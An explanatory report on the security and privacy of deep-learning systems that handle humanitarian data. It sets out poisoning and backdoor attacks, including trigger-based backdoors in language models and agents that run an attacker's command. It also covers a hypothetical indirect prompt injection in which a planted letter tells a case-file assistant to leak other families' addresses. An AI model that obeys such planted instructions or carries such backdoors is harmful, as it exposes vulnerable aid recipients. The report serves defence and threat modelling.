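# Security and privacy of deep-learning systems: attacks, defences and the protection of humanitarian data

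## How deep-learning systems work, and where they can be attacked

Deep learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program called a neural network learns from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Aid agencies and governments now apply machine learning to humanitarian data, the records an organisation collects about people affected by conflict, disaster or displacement in order to help or protect them. A neural network has the weaknesses of any software, as well as others that come from its dependence on data. Someone can corrupt the examples it learns from, craft an input that produces a wrong output, or query the finished program until its answers reveal facts about the people in the examples. Researchers call the study of these attacks adversarial machine learning.

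Research on attacking machine-learning systems grew out of work on spam filters. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a reference report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), dates the first attacks on spam filters to 2004, when researchers showed that a message could be altered to get past the simple statistical filters of the time. In 2013 two teams independently found an efficient way to compute inputs altered to fool neural networks, including image classifiers. More than 11,000 papers on the subject appeared between 2021 and July 2024.

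### Parameters, training and prediction

A neural network performs a long series of arithmetic operations on its input, a list of numbers such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. Each unit in the network multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds the products and a constant, and passes the result on, often after replacing negative values with zero. The units are arranged in layers, and the output of each layer is the input of the next. The weights and constants are the model's parameters. A face-recognition network has millions of them and a large language model has billions.

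Training sets the parameters. Take a toy model with a single parameter, *w*, which predicts a household's daily spending by multiplying its daily phone calls by *w*. Suppose *w* is 2, and a household that makes 3 calls spends 9. The prediction is 6. The loss, a measure of error, is here the squared difference, which is also 9. Calculus gives the slope of the loss with respect to *w*, in this case −18, so a slightly larger *w* would reduce the error. Training takes a small step in that direction, say 0.01 × 18, which moves *w* to 2.18 and the prediction to 6.54. Gradient descent does the same for all parameters at once, over many examples and many passes:

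θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for the parameters, L for the average loss over the examples, ∇L for the list of slopes (the gradient) and η for the step size.

After training, the parameters stay fixed and the model makes predictions on new inputs. A classifier computes a raw score *z* for each possible answer and converts these into confidence scores, which are positive and add up to one, usually by *p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ). A confidence of 0.95 can be read as a 95% chance of being right only if tests have shown that the model is right about that often on predictions with that score. Confidence scores also matter for privacy, because models tend to be more confident on examples from their training data than on new ones.

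Many systems use the numbers in a network's later layers instead of its final output. This list of numbers, often several hundred long, is called an embedding. Training places the embeddings of similar inputs close together, so two photographs of the same woman should have much closer embeddings than photographs of two different women. A face embedding stored for matching is called a biometric template. Text embeddings work the same way and make it possible to search documents by meaning.

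Few aid organisations train a large network from scratch. Most download one that somebody else has trained and, if it does not quite suit their task, fine-tune it by continuing gradient descent on a smaller set of their own examples. Reusing a network saves a great deal of money, but whatever the first trainer put into the parameters, by accident or on purpose, may still be there after fine-tuning.

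### Three systems that handle humanitarian data

People who flee may register for food twice, under different spellings or in different places. *Every meal counts* describes how the World Food Programme (WFP), the United Nations food-aid agency, looks for such duplicates with its Enterprise Deduplication Service. The software uses names and photographs to flag pairs of records that seem to belong to the same person, and a staff member then decides. WFP built the service on open-source AI models, has deployed it in Mali, and has piloted it in seven other countries, including Afghanistan and Somalia. WFP says the Mali pilot saved more than US$431,000 in six months.

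Another WFP tool shows more clearly how a similarity score becomes a decision. *Biometric Deduplication*, a manual page for WFP's SCOPE registration system, gives the cut-offs that a commercial matcher applies to fingerprints and face scans. A score below 96 counts as unique, a score from 96 to 144 goes to a human adjudicator, and a score above 144 counts as a duplicate. An error at the upper cut-off can make a family lose its registration, and so its food, if staff then confirm it. An error at the lower cut-off lets someone collect a second ration. Errors can also be more common for some groups than others. *Harnessing the potential of artificial intelligence for humanitarian action* (2022) cites research in which commercial face recognition was less accurate for women with darker skin. Those products are now old, so a current matcher needs to be tested on the people it will serve. A leak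 from a face matcher harms everyone in the register, and they cannot change their faces as they could a password.

In 2020 Togo's government wanted to extend Novissi, its pandemic cash programme, to the rural poor, but it had no register of household income. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) describes how researchers surveyed a sample of phone subscribers, matched the answers to the subscribers' phone metadata, and trained a model to predict poverty from phone use. According to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Using Mobile Phone and Satellite Data to Target Emergency Cash Transfers*, the raw records held the date, time, duration and cell tower of calls and texts, along with data use and mobile-money transactions. The researchers condensed these into statistics such as the average mobile-money balance. The model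 gave each subscriber a single score, and the programme paid those who fell below a cut-off.

That number is rough. In the 100 cantons (small districts) where the rural programme ran, the model missed 53% of the people it was meant to reach, compared with 59% to 78% for the other methods available to the government. People without a phone got no score, and in rural areas only 33% of women had a phone, compared with 71% of men. Accuracy also varies a great deal from place to place. Aiken, Blumenstock and Milusheva ran parallel experiments in Afghanistan, Côte d'Ivoire, Malawi and Togo, and report correlations between predicted and surveyed consumption that range from 0.04, which is close to noise, to 0.54.

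A leak of the underlying records would harm people who never asked for aid. *Expanding Perspectives on Data Privacy* (2024) reports that each mobile-money record in Togo contains the phone numbers of both parties, the time, the amount and both balances. By combining these records with cell-tower data, an armed group could work out who supports whom and roughly where these people sleep.

A model that scores poverty does not have to be a neural network. *Can Strategic Data Collection Improve the Performance of Poverty Prediction Models?* (2022) applied a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to the Togo data. Researchers writing on the World Bank's Data Blog compared three types of model and found that two tree-based methods did best. Attackers can poison, probe or copy tree models too, and only the attacks that need a gradient do not apply to them directly.

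The remaining example is a case-file assistant, a composite rather than one agency's product. The system first splits the case files into passages and computes an embedding for each. When a caseworker types a question, such as which families in a settlement have reported threats, the system embeds the question, finds the nearest passages and places them in a language model's input with the operator's standing instructions. The model then writes an answer by predicting one fragment of text after another. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. A wrong answer may lead a caseworker to overlook a threat, and a leaked answer may reveal a woman's location to her violent husband. Some staff will not wait for an approved tool. In an interview with Mukherjee (2026), *AI is an accelerator, not replacement for humans*, WFP's chief data officer spoke of "shadow AI", the use of AI tools without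 institutional safeguards.

### Where each attack enters

To build and run a deep-learning system, an organisation collects data, trains or downloads a model, releases it, uses it to answer queries, and updates it. Each stage exposes the system to different attacks.

Poisoning attacks happen during data collection and training. The attacker inserts or alters training examples, or changes their labels, so that the finished model makes errors the attacker chose or becomes useless to everyone. A survey respondent who hides his motorcycle poisons a poverty-scoring model very slightly, but an organised group doing the same could shift its scores. In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a trigger to some training examples and gives them the wrong label, so that the model behaves normally until the trigger appears. Vassilev and colleagues describe face-recognition backdoors triggered by ordinary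 sunglasses or earrings. An attacker can also alter a model's parameters directly, for instance by publishing a doctored model for others to download.

How an organisation releases a model determines what an attacker can reach. Anyone with a copy of the model file can inspect every parameter (white-box access), while outsiders who can only query the model see just its inputs and outputs (black-box access).

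Attackers use adversarial examples at the query stage. The attacker takes an input *x* and searches for a version *x′*, no further from *x* than a perturbation limit *r*, that makes the model err. With white-box access, the attacker uses gradients as training does, but to raise the loss by changing the input while the parameters stay fixed. With black-box access, the attacker estimates the gradients from repeated queries, typically fewer than 1,000 with recent methods, or crafts the example on a substitute model and hopes that it transfers. To collect two rations, someone would need a photograph that a clerk accepts but the matcher fails to link to the earlier one. Many real attempts are cruder. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking company ID.me counted more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks, some of them with masks, deepfakes or pictures of other people.

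Membership inference also works through queries. An attacker who already has a person's record tries to find out whether it was in the training data. A model's loss is usually lower on records it trained on, so an unusually confident and correct answer is evidence that the record was included. If the training set is a list of torture survivors or former fighters, confirming that someone's record is in it reveals that they are one.

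Recovery of records goes further, because it gives attackers content they did not have. In training-data extraction, they get a model to reproduce actual training records, for example by giving a language model the opening words of a document and letting it continue. Model inversion is less exact and reconstructs features typical of a person or class from the model's outputs or parameters. If each class in a face classifier is one person, a typical image of the class may be enough to recognise that person.

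In model extraction, the attacker tries to copy the model itself. The attacker either sends the model many queries and uses the answers to train a copy that behaves much like the original, or observes the device on which the model runs. Attackers often use the copy to prepare further attacks, because they have white-box access to it and can take their time creating adversarial examples.

Prompt injection affects language models, which receive instructions and data through the same channel. An attacker adds instructions to the input, and the model follows them against the operator's intent. The attacker may type these instructions directly (direct injection) or plant them in a document the system later retrieves (indirect injection). For example, a letter uploaded to a case file could tell the assistant to include other families' addresses in its next answer. A caseworker who then asks a legitimate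 question may trigger the disclosure without noticing.

Each time a model is retrained, attackers get another chance to poison its training data. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which updated itself from conversations on Twitter, went offline in 2016 after less than a day because users had fed it abuse. But updates are hard to avoid. In Togo, Aiken and colleagues found that using a model or phone data about 18 months out of date reduced precision by 10% to 14%, nearly as much as the method had gained over targeting by district.

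### The NIST taxonomy

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the attacker's goal, capability and knowledge, as well as by stage. They also distinguish predictive systems, which output a label or number, from generative ones, which output text or images. The face matcher and the poverty scorer are predictive, and the case-file assistant is generative.

An attacker may aim to make a system unavailable, make it produce wrong outputs (a violation of integrity), or obtain restricted information (a compromise of privacy). Stealing the model's parameters counts as a privacy compromise even if no person's data leaks. With generative systems, a fourth goal is misuse, which means getting around the owner's limits on outputs. An attacker's capability is what they can control or reach.

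| Attack | Stage | Goal | Capability needed | System |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning, including backdoors | Collection, training, updates | Integrity or availability; in generative systems also privacy and misuse | Control of training data, parameters or source code | Both |
| Adversarial example | Queries | Integrity | Control of the input, or query access | Predictive |
| Membership inference | Queries | Privacy | Query access | Both |
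| Model inversion | Queries | Privacy | Query access | Predictive |
| Training-data extraction | Queries | Privacy | Query access | Generative |
| Model extraction | Queries | Privacy | Query access | Both |
| Direct prompt injection | Queries | Any of the four | Query access | Generative |
| Indirect prompt injection | Queries | Integrity, availability or privacy | Control of a document the model reads | Generative |

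Some rows understate what a capability involves. A backdoor, for example, normally requires the attacker to plant a trigger during training and then present it when the system is in use.

An attacker's knowledge of a model can range from white-box to black-box, with many cases in between. For example, an attacker may know the model's design but not its parameters, or its parameters but not its training data. An agency's face matcher built on open-source models probably falls between the two extremes even if the agency never publishes its own version, because an attacker who guesses the base model can download it and practise attacks on it.

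### A data breach and a leak through the model

In an ordinary breach, an intruder gets into a computer and copies records, as has happened to aid agencies. Passwords, patches, encryption and access rules defend against such attacks, which NIST leaves to conventional cybersecurity. An attacker can also get data out through the model without breaking in, by sending queries that the system is there to answer and that look like ordinary use in the log.

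This is possible because the parameters are computed from the training records and can retain traces of them. Neural networks have enough capacity to memorise arbitrary data, and theoretical work suggests that the best accuracy on some tasks requires a degree of memorisation. Deleting the original database therefore does not remove what the model retains. Cryptography that hides the data during training does not remove it either, because users can still query the finished model. However, a database breach usually exposes complete, exact records, whereas membership inference gives only a probability that one person's record was in the training data.

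The three systems expose personal data in different ways. If a face matcher runs on a downloaded model that was never fine-tuned on registrants, its parameters contain nothing about them, and the danger lies in the database of photographs and templates stored beside it. The parameters of a poverty scorer like Togo's could leak information about the 8,915 subscribers in the phone survey that supplied its training examples, while a breach of the phone records would expose every subscriber in them. A case-file assistant is given the files again with each question, so its most likely leak is an answer containing a passage that the person asking had no right to see.

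## Deciding which attackers the system must withstand

An aid agency cannot defend its systems against everyone. Keeping a hostile intelligence service out of a database takes different work from stopping someone from claiming a second ration, and most agencies have few people to do either. A threat model is a written statement of who might attack a system, what they want, what they know and what they can reach. To write one, an agency lists the assets it has to protect and traces each through the places that store it and the people who handle it. For each place, it notes who would want the asset, how they could get at it and what harm would follow. It can then decide which attacks it must prevent, which it only needs to detect and which it will accept.

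### Assets, and why a name on a list can be the secret

The main assets are the records, the biometric templates or other embeddings computed from them, the model, and the decisions staff make with its help. An attacker can copy the first three and manipulate the decisions, so that a family is removed from the food list or a stranger is added to it. Availability also matters, because an agency that cannot open its register on distribution day has failed people even if no outsider has read it.

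People usually grade records by their contents and rank a medical history above a name. In humanitarian data the name alone may need hiding, since its presence on a list can show that someone is a detainee, a former soldier or a witness. How much it shows depends on who gets onto the list, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

odds after a match = odds before × P(listed | soldier) / P(listed | not a soldier)

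In an invented example, 2% of the men in a town once served in the army. An army payroll lists 90% of them and, through errors, 0.1% of the other men. Finding a man on the payroll multiplies the odds that he served by 900, which raises the probability from 2% to about 95%. If a national identity register covers soldiers and civilians equally well, finding him there doesn't change the odds unless the record gives his occupation. A weaker clue that multiplies the odds by only 10 raises the probability from 2% to 17%, which may be enough for an armed group to kill him.

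Human Rights Watch's *New Evidence that Biometric Data Systems Imperil Afghans*, published in March 2022, describes how Taliban forces detained a former Afghan commander for 12 days in November 2021, took his fingerprints and scanned his irises with a handheld device. They told him they would kill him if the check confirmed that he had been in the military. The device found no match, and they let him go. A biometric matcher is designed to check whether a person is in a database, so the Taliban could test for membership without attacking a model. Anyone who holds the matcher and its database can do the same.

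### Following the data to the people who can reach it

Many people handle a single record at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). Le Blond, Cuevas and colleagues interviewed 27 of its field workers, lawyers, managers and IT staff in 2017 for *On Enforcing the Digital Immunity of a Large Humanitarian Organization*. Most field workers still filled in paper forms and typed them up at the ICRC's office in the country. Data about detainees, missing people and civilians under threat then went to headquarters in Geneva, which kept a separate database for each country. Data from relief work generally stayed in the local office.

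A record's legal protection changes as it moves between organisations and places. The ICRC and the United Nations have privileges and immunities that put their premises and archives beyond the reach of any government that respects them. Ordinary charities have none. The ICRC also has the right, which the UN lacks, to refuse any court order to disclose information. By 2016 it had secured its legal status with 103 countries, but in some others it still had to rely on negotiation. Its immunity does not cover patient data that its doctors collect in a state hospital, so a government could be entitled to see those records but barred from similar ones in an ICRC office.

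Some attackers will threaten a person who has the password. Locally hired ICRC staff are more vulnerable to such threats because they have families in the country, whereas foreign staff can leave the next day. Some delegations, as the ICRC calls its country offices, therefore gave administrator rights only to foreign or regional staff. The separate databases also reduce this risk, but they made it hard for staff to combine cases from the four countries involved in the Lake Chad crisis.

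The interviewees told Le Blond and colleagues that armed groups and states might want to learn whether a wanted person had received medical care or was in a particular prison. In the Americas, criminals track people who have reported a missing relative or who know about a burial site. Attackers have used stolen files to find and silence such people.

Vendors and applicants belong in the threat model too. A vendor may host the database, supply the matcher or publish the model behind the matcher. When a caseworker pastes a file into a commercial chatbot, the chatbot's owner becomes a vendor. Applicants have a reason to game any rule that decides who gets help. Someone just above the cut-off in a programme like Togo's Novissi might change how he uses his phone to qualify. But he controls only his own data and stands to gain one household's payment.

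A threat model should also state whom the agency trusts, and with what. Wang, Lueks and colleagues (2023) did this in *Not Yet Another Digital ID* for an aid-distribution system designed with the ICRC. They assume that recipients may cheat but that the registration desk is honest, because a dishonest desk could enrol anybody. They trust the stations that hand out the goods, often run by other organisations, to stop recipients from collecting twice, but not to tell auditors truthfully how much they gave out. They trust nobody except the recipient to keep biometric data private.

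### Three losses of humanitarian data

On 9 November 2021, intruders broke into servers that held data from the Red Cross's work reuniting families. They used a flaw in an authentication program. A patch existed, but the ICRC had not applied it in time, according to ICRC (2022). The intruders then posed as legitimate users or administrators, which let them access the data even though it was encrypted. Anti-malware software caught some of their files but missed most, which they had written to evade it. Newly installed monitoring software led to their discovery about 70 days after the break-in, and on 18 January 2022 the ICRC confirmed that they had had access to the data.

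The servers held information on more than 515,000 people, including missing people, their families and detainees. The information came from at least 60 national Red Cross and Red Crescent societies, according to the ICRC's *Sophisticated cyber-attack targets Red Cross Red Crescent data on 500,000 people* (2022). ITPro's *Red Cross "appalled" by data breach targeting 515,000 vulnerable people* places the breach at a Swiss partner that managed data storage for the ICRC, which is a reason to list hosting companies in a threat model. By June 2022 the ICRC had received no ransom demand and knew of no publication or sale of the data, but it had to presume that the intruders had copied it. It did not know who the intruders were. Staff phoned or wrote to the people affected, and sometimes travelled to remote communities to warn them.

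Foreign donors had paid for large biometric and payroll systems in Afghanistan, and the Taliban inherited or captured parts of them when they took power in August 2021. Human Rights Watch examined six of these systems. A US military database held records of at least 2.5 million people in Afghanistan. Taliban forces reportedly captured some of the handheld devices that supplied it with data. Two US military personnel said that each device could store several thousand profiles, including which US agency a person worked for.

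It is much less certain what data the Taliban can search, and Biometric Update's *Evidence of Taliban attempting biometric searches leaves data access unclear* is rightly cautious about this. One former official told a journalist that the Taliban had access to the army and police payroll system, which contains biometrics and the names of relatives. A former government adviser, citing staff who worked with the system, said that the ministries lost access a week before Kabul fell and that these staff believed the US had removed the servers. The evidence that the Taliban have used such data is mostly testimony. A judge in hiding said that Taliban members went to her mother's home, an address she believed existed only in the Supreme Court's payroll system. Journalists had also reported in 2016 and 2017 that Taliban fighters scanned bus passengers and executed those they identified as security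 forces, though Privacy International's *Afghanistan* notes that nobody knows where that data came from.

The uncertainty itself caused harm. Context's *A year on, Afghans hide out fearing death by data* reports that a year after the takeover, tens of thousands of Afghans were still in hiding, afraid that the Taliban would track them through such systems. Some had seen the danger long before the donors acted on it. Five judges had left their profession off their identity-card applications, and an army officer had listed himself as a farmer, though he could not falsify his fingerprints.

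The third loss was in Gaza, where on 14 May 2026 someone gained access to the application through which Palestinians register for aid from WFP. The breach exposed data on about 600,000 households and may be the largest known breach of aid recipients' data, according to Goldberg and Loy in *Data of 600000 Gaza households exposed in WFP cyber attack*. The data included names, identity numbers, phone numbers and locations, in some cases down to the neighbourhood. More than 2 million people, most of Gaza's population, had submitted information to the application, so knowing that someone registered reveals little about them. The danger is that the locations and phone numbers could help someone find or deceive a particular person.

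WFP told the people affected 17 days after the breach. An anonymous whistleblower told Goldberg and Loy that an outside expert had warned the agency before the breach about weaknesses in the application, and that headquarters had assured local staff that the problem was fixed. WFP said it could not answer specific questions about the timeline. Antoniuk reported in *UN food agency investigates breach exposing data of Gaza aid recipients* that WFP has not said how the attackers got in or who they may be. A 2022 audit had already found that WFP's Palestine operation had not assessed the risks of collecting personal data, which a threat model requires, because it lacked the technical capacity.

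Nobody has reported an attack on a model in any of these cases. The ICRC suffered a conventional network intrusion, the Taliban seized equipment, and in Gaza an outsider got into a registration application. For an agency, patching the server is therefore a higher priority than hardening the face matcher.

### How often attackers target machine learning

Reports of attacks on models outside laboratories are scarce. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 139 people who work with machine learning, most of them in the US and Europe. Some reported evasion (inputs made to fool a model) or poisoning, but ordinary security problems, such as poor access control, were more common and worried respondents more. Respondents who dismissed an attack as irrelevant often did so because the way they used the model made the attack infeasible.

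Researchers have argued that the academic literature exaggerates the danger. Apruzzese and colleagues wrote that "real attackers don't compute gradients". *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) recounts that they looked for someone who had used gradients to craft a real attack and could not identify anyone. An outsider trying to get past an intrusion detector, which is software that looks for attacks in network traffic, normally has neither its parameters nor any way to query it. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) adds that the practical attacks on such systems are simple changes to the traffic that require no knowledge of the model.

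Collections of incidents are weaker evidence than their size suggests. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, includes "real-world" cases in which academics tested a live product without malice, and *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) points out that it is often unclear who else would want to carry out the attack. The AI Incident Database is larger, with 1,130 entries up to December 2024 when *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) drew on it, 320 of them involving the AI vendors under study. But the database covers failures of every kind, so these figures are not counts of attacks. It also includes only what journalists, users and researchers have noticed and submitted.

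Perhaps attacks happen but go unnoticed. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) reports that Kumar and colleagues (2020) interviewed 28 organisations and found that most machine-learning engineers and incident responders lacked the skills to secure machine-learning systems. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) reports a finding by Boenisch and colleagues that 24% of practitioners had heard of none of the common attacks they were asked about, though almost two thirds rated security as important or very important. The survey by Grosse and colleagues has a related weakness, because only 29% of its respondents said they knew about attacks on machine learning, and people who know little about an attack may not recognise one.

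Being unaware of attacks does not show that they took place, and the same argument could be made for any threat. How much can be inferred from the absence of known attacks depends on the type of attack. When applicants fool a face matcher, duplicate registrations should turn up in field checks, so an agency that looks for duplicates and finds few has some evidence that this is rare. Membership inference leaves no such trace, and a victim whom an armed group targets as a result may never learn why. An agency that keeps no log of queries therefore has no grounds for saying that nobody has tried it.

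The argument about gradients is also weaker for face matchers built on open-source models than for intrusion detectors, because an applicant can practise on the public version at home. The applicant would still have to get the result past a clerk with a camera, and could get a similar effect by squinting or turning away. On this evidence, crude evasion needs attention now, and gradient-based evasion is worth testing. The risk of leaks through a model has to be judged from what an attacker could do, because incident records contain almost no information about it.

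The list of capable attackers is also growing. The ICRC judged the 2021 intrusion sophisticated partly because the intruders used tools and concealment techniques that few groups possess. AI agents, which are language models that operate software over many steps with little supervision, make a skilled attack weaker evidence of who is behind it. If an agent can find an unpatched server, write code to exploit it and move on through the network, a criminal gang or a small armed group can attempt what once took a team of specialists. An agency should therefore no longer assume that its less skilled enemies cannot break in. From the day a critical patch is released until it is installed, the agency should assume that any of them could exploit the flaw. Agents help much less with seizing a device or threatening a clerk's family.

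### A threat model for a face matcher

Suppose an agency uses face matching to find duplicate registrations. It downloaded an open-source model and did not fine-tune it. Clerks photograph applicants in person, a vendor's server stores the photographs and templates, and staff review possible duplicates. Applicants never see a score, and outsiders cannot send queries. The table gives one reasonable judgement of which attackers this system must withstand.

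| Attacker | Aim | Way in | Likely harm | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State or armed group hostile to registrants | Find or identify particular people | Network intrusion; seized server or device; legal demand; threats to staff | Detention or killing, which nothing can undo | Prevent: collect less, patch quickly, keep data out of reach, rehearse deletion |
| Criminals | Money | Network intrusion; stolen password | Fraud against registrants; extortion | Prevent: patch, require a second login factor, separate systems |
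| Bribed or coerced employee | Look someone up; approve a false registration | Own account | One person exposed, or the whole register if an administrator | Limit access by need and exposure to threats; log searches |
| Hosting vendor | Usually none, but others may compel or breach it | Holds photographs and templates | Same as a breach of the agency | Prevent: encrypt with keys the vendor lacks; check which law applies |
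| Publisher of the base model | Plant a backdoor | Supplies the model file | Chosen faces escape matching | Check the file before use |
| Applicant seeking a second ration | Avoid a match | Pose, glasses, make-up | One extra ration per success | Detect: supervise photographs and sample for duplicates; accept some loss |
| Person with a grudge | Get another family removed | Registers a look-alike or an altered photograph | A family loses its food | Prevent: never remove a family on a score alone; allow appeals |

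Of the attackers in the table, most research on adversarial examples considers only the applicant, who does the least damage. The agency can reasonably weigh the applicant's extra rations against the cost of stopping him. It should not make the same trade-off for the first row, because even a small chance that an armed group obtains the register may be too much. The surest protection against that is not to keep a central register. Wang and colleagues describe the ICRC's policy, which calls for biometric templates to stay on a device held by the person concerned whenever possible.

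Small changes to the system would alter these judgements. If applicants registered by uploading photographs from their own phones, they could edit every pixel and try again with new accounts, which would make carefully computed adversarial examples practical. If the agency fine-tuned the model on its registrants, a stolen model file could reveal information about them. The agency would also need to reassess every row if the host government or vendor changed, if it agreed to share data with another agency, or if it planned to leave the country.

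## Checking training data and downloaded models for tampering

Anyone who trains a model or handles its training data can poison it. That includes whoever trained a face matcher that an agency downloads, and everyone who handled the survey used to train an agency's own poverty model. The known cases outside laboratories mostly involve systems that keep learning from what strangers send them. Vassilev and colleagues describe spammers who sent Google's Gmail filter millions of emails meant to corrupt its training. They also describe how near-copies of a ransomware program, submitted through a popular virus-sharing platform, caused the malware-scanning service VirusTotal to misclassify that ransomware family. An agency can avoid such attacks by keeping a model fixed between updates and checking the new data before each one.

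### How training absorbs bad records

Training lowers the average loss, which gives a forged record the same weight as an honest one:

L(θ) = (1/*N*) × (sum of losses on honest records + sum of losses on forged records)

Here *N* is the total number of records. The effect of the forged records depends on how they relate to the honest ones.

If an attacker's records contradict the honest ones, the model gets worse for everyone. Consider again the toy model that predicts a household's daily spending by multiplying its phone calls by *w*. Suppose 100 households each make 3 calls and spend 9, so the best *w* is 3. An attacker replaces five of the records with households that make 30 calls and spend nothing. With squared loss, the best *w* is Σ*xy* / Σ*x*², where *x* is calls and *y* is spending, and it falls to 0.48. The model now predicts that a household making 3 calls spends 1.4. If the attacker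 has to use believable values and instead enters five households with 3 calls and no spending, *w* falls only to 2.85. Damage this general usually shows up as soon as someone tests the model on honest data.

An attack that changes the model's answer for only one person is much harder to notice. The attacker adds several records that resemble the target's but carry the wrong label, and training lowers the loss by changing the model's answer for records like these. A large network has enough parameters to fit them without changing its answers elsewhere, so overall accuracy stays almost the same. If somebody else assigns the labels, the attacker can alter the content instead, for example by editing a photograph of person A so that it still looks like A but has an embedding close to the target's. The labeller correctly writes "A", and training then shifts the model's answer for the target towards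 A as well.

The same approach works on a group, such as every household in one district. Vassilev and colleagues note that Jagielski and colleagues proved an impossibility result for defences against such attacks, and that the number of records an attacker must forge is proportional to the size of the group. An official who wants one minority to score as less poor would need to corrupt only records that resemble that minority's.

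In a backdoor attack, the forged records contain a trigger that clean records lack. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg gave the first example in *BadNets* (2017). They copied some images of handwritten digits, brightened a single pixel in the bottom right corner of each copy, changed its label, and trained a standard network on the enlarged set. That corner was dark in every clean image, so the network could lower its loss on the forged images by associating the bright pixel with the new label, without raising its loss on the clean ones. Gu and colleagues tried all 90 pairings of a true digit with a false label. The error rate on clean images was never more than 0.17 percentage points above that of a network trained only on clean images, while at least 99.9% of images with the bright pixel got the label the attacker wanted.

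They then trained a road-sign detector on images in which some stop signs had a yellow square the size of a Post-it note and were labelled "speed limit". The detector misread about 90% of stop signs with the square. When they stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the detector reported a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. Image triggers still work on newer models. *BackdoorVLM* (2025) tested triggers on LLaVA-1.5, a model that reads both images and text. The triggers that performed poorly when 1% of the training examples were poisoned all worked reliably at about 5%.

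Wang and Luan (2026) point out in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* that poisoning can also make a model leak more about who was in its training data. Participants in federated learning can poison a shared model through the updates they send.

### How many records an attacker needs

Researchers used to express the amount of poisoned data an attacker needs as a share of the training data. Large models therefore looked fairly safe, because most attackers could not plant even 0.1% of the text these models train on. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested experimentally whether attackers need to poison a fixed share of the data.

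They trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model was trained on about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, so the largest model's training set had over 20 times as much text as the smallest's. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 forged documents through each training set. Each forged document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets, according to Anthropic) and 400 to 900 random tokens. They also trained versions of the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text. Three runs of each combination produced 72 models.

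The backdoor was meant to make a model write gibberish after the trigger. Souly and colleagues measured this with perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger meant visibly garbled text. The attack failed with 100 forged documents, but 250 were enough to raise perplexity by more than 200 at every model size tested. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

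The experiment tested only a simple behaviour, producing gibberish, and harder ones may need more examples. The largest model was small by commercial standards, and Souly and colleagues did not put these models through post-training, the further training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. In a separate test, with a backdoor that switched the output from English to German, more training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

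Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) have since answered part of this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned only the initial training text of models with up to 4 billion parameters, then used clean data to train the models as agents that type commands on a computer. The backdoor survived this later training. With 0.1% of the text poisoned, the largest agent ran the attacker's command in at least one of 32 attempts on about 92% of test prompts that contained the more effective kind of trigger. The attack still succeeded sometimes with 0.0005% poisoned, or about 500,000 tokens, which is close to the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents.

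Aid agencies fine-tune models far more often than they train them from scratch, and the number of poisoned examples matters in fine-tuning too. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on between 1,000 and 100,000 clean examples, plus varying numbers of poisoned ones. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the backdoor worked, and the amount of clean data made little difference. If 250 of the 50,000 records in a fine-tuning set are forged, adding another 50,000 clean records would halve the forged share from 0.5% to 0.25% without removing the backdoor.

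Other attacks have needed fewer or more than 250 poisoned examples. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) poisoned 90 of 4,500 examples (2%) that taught a model to refuse harmful requests, and the trigger then worked more than 90% of the time. *SilentCall* (2026) planted hidden tool calls in an agent. In its 161 training runs, no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even in a dataset where 750 was 49% of the total, and success became common only at about 1,000. In a set of 50,000, 90 examples would be about 0.2% and 1,000 would be 2%. These results all come from language models, so poisoning a poverty scorer may take more or fewer examples.

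Anthropic argues that the finding helps attackers less than it seems to, because their main difficulty was always getting anything into the training data. This is a fair point about a company that trains on text from the web, but a much weaker one about an aid agency, whose enumerators (the people who carry out its surveys) add records to the training data every day. An enumerator who does ten interviews a day could forge 250 records in five working weeks.

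A poisoned model can do harm without any trigger. In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study, Alber and colleagues put vaccine misinformation into a widely used training dataset. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that they replaced one million of 100 billion tokens, using 2,000 generated articles, and that harmful content in the model's output rose by 4.8%. Scores on standard language benchmarks did not change, according to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*. Anyone who asks such a model about vaccines may get bad advice, including a nurse using an agency's health assistant built on it.

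Alber and colleagues also built a filter that checks answers against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of accepted medical relationships. It caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, and 81.3% of the answers it flagged were harmful. An agency could use a filter like this to check medical advice, but it has no equivalent reference for checking whether a family owns a motorcycle.

### Downloaded models and the software around them

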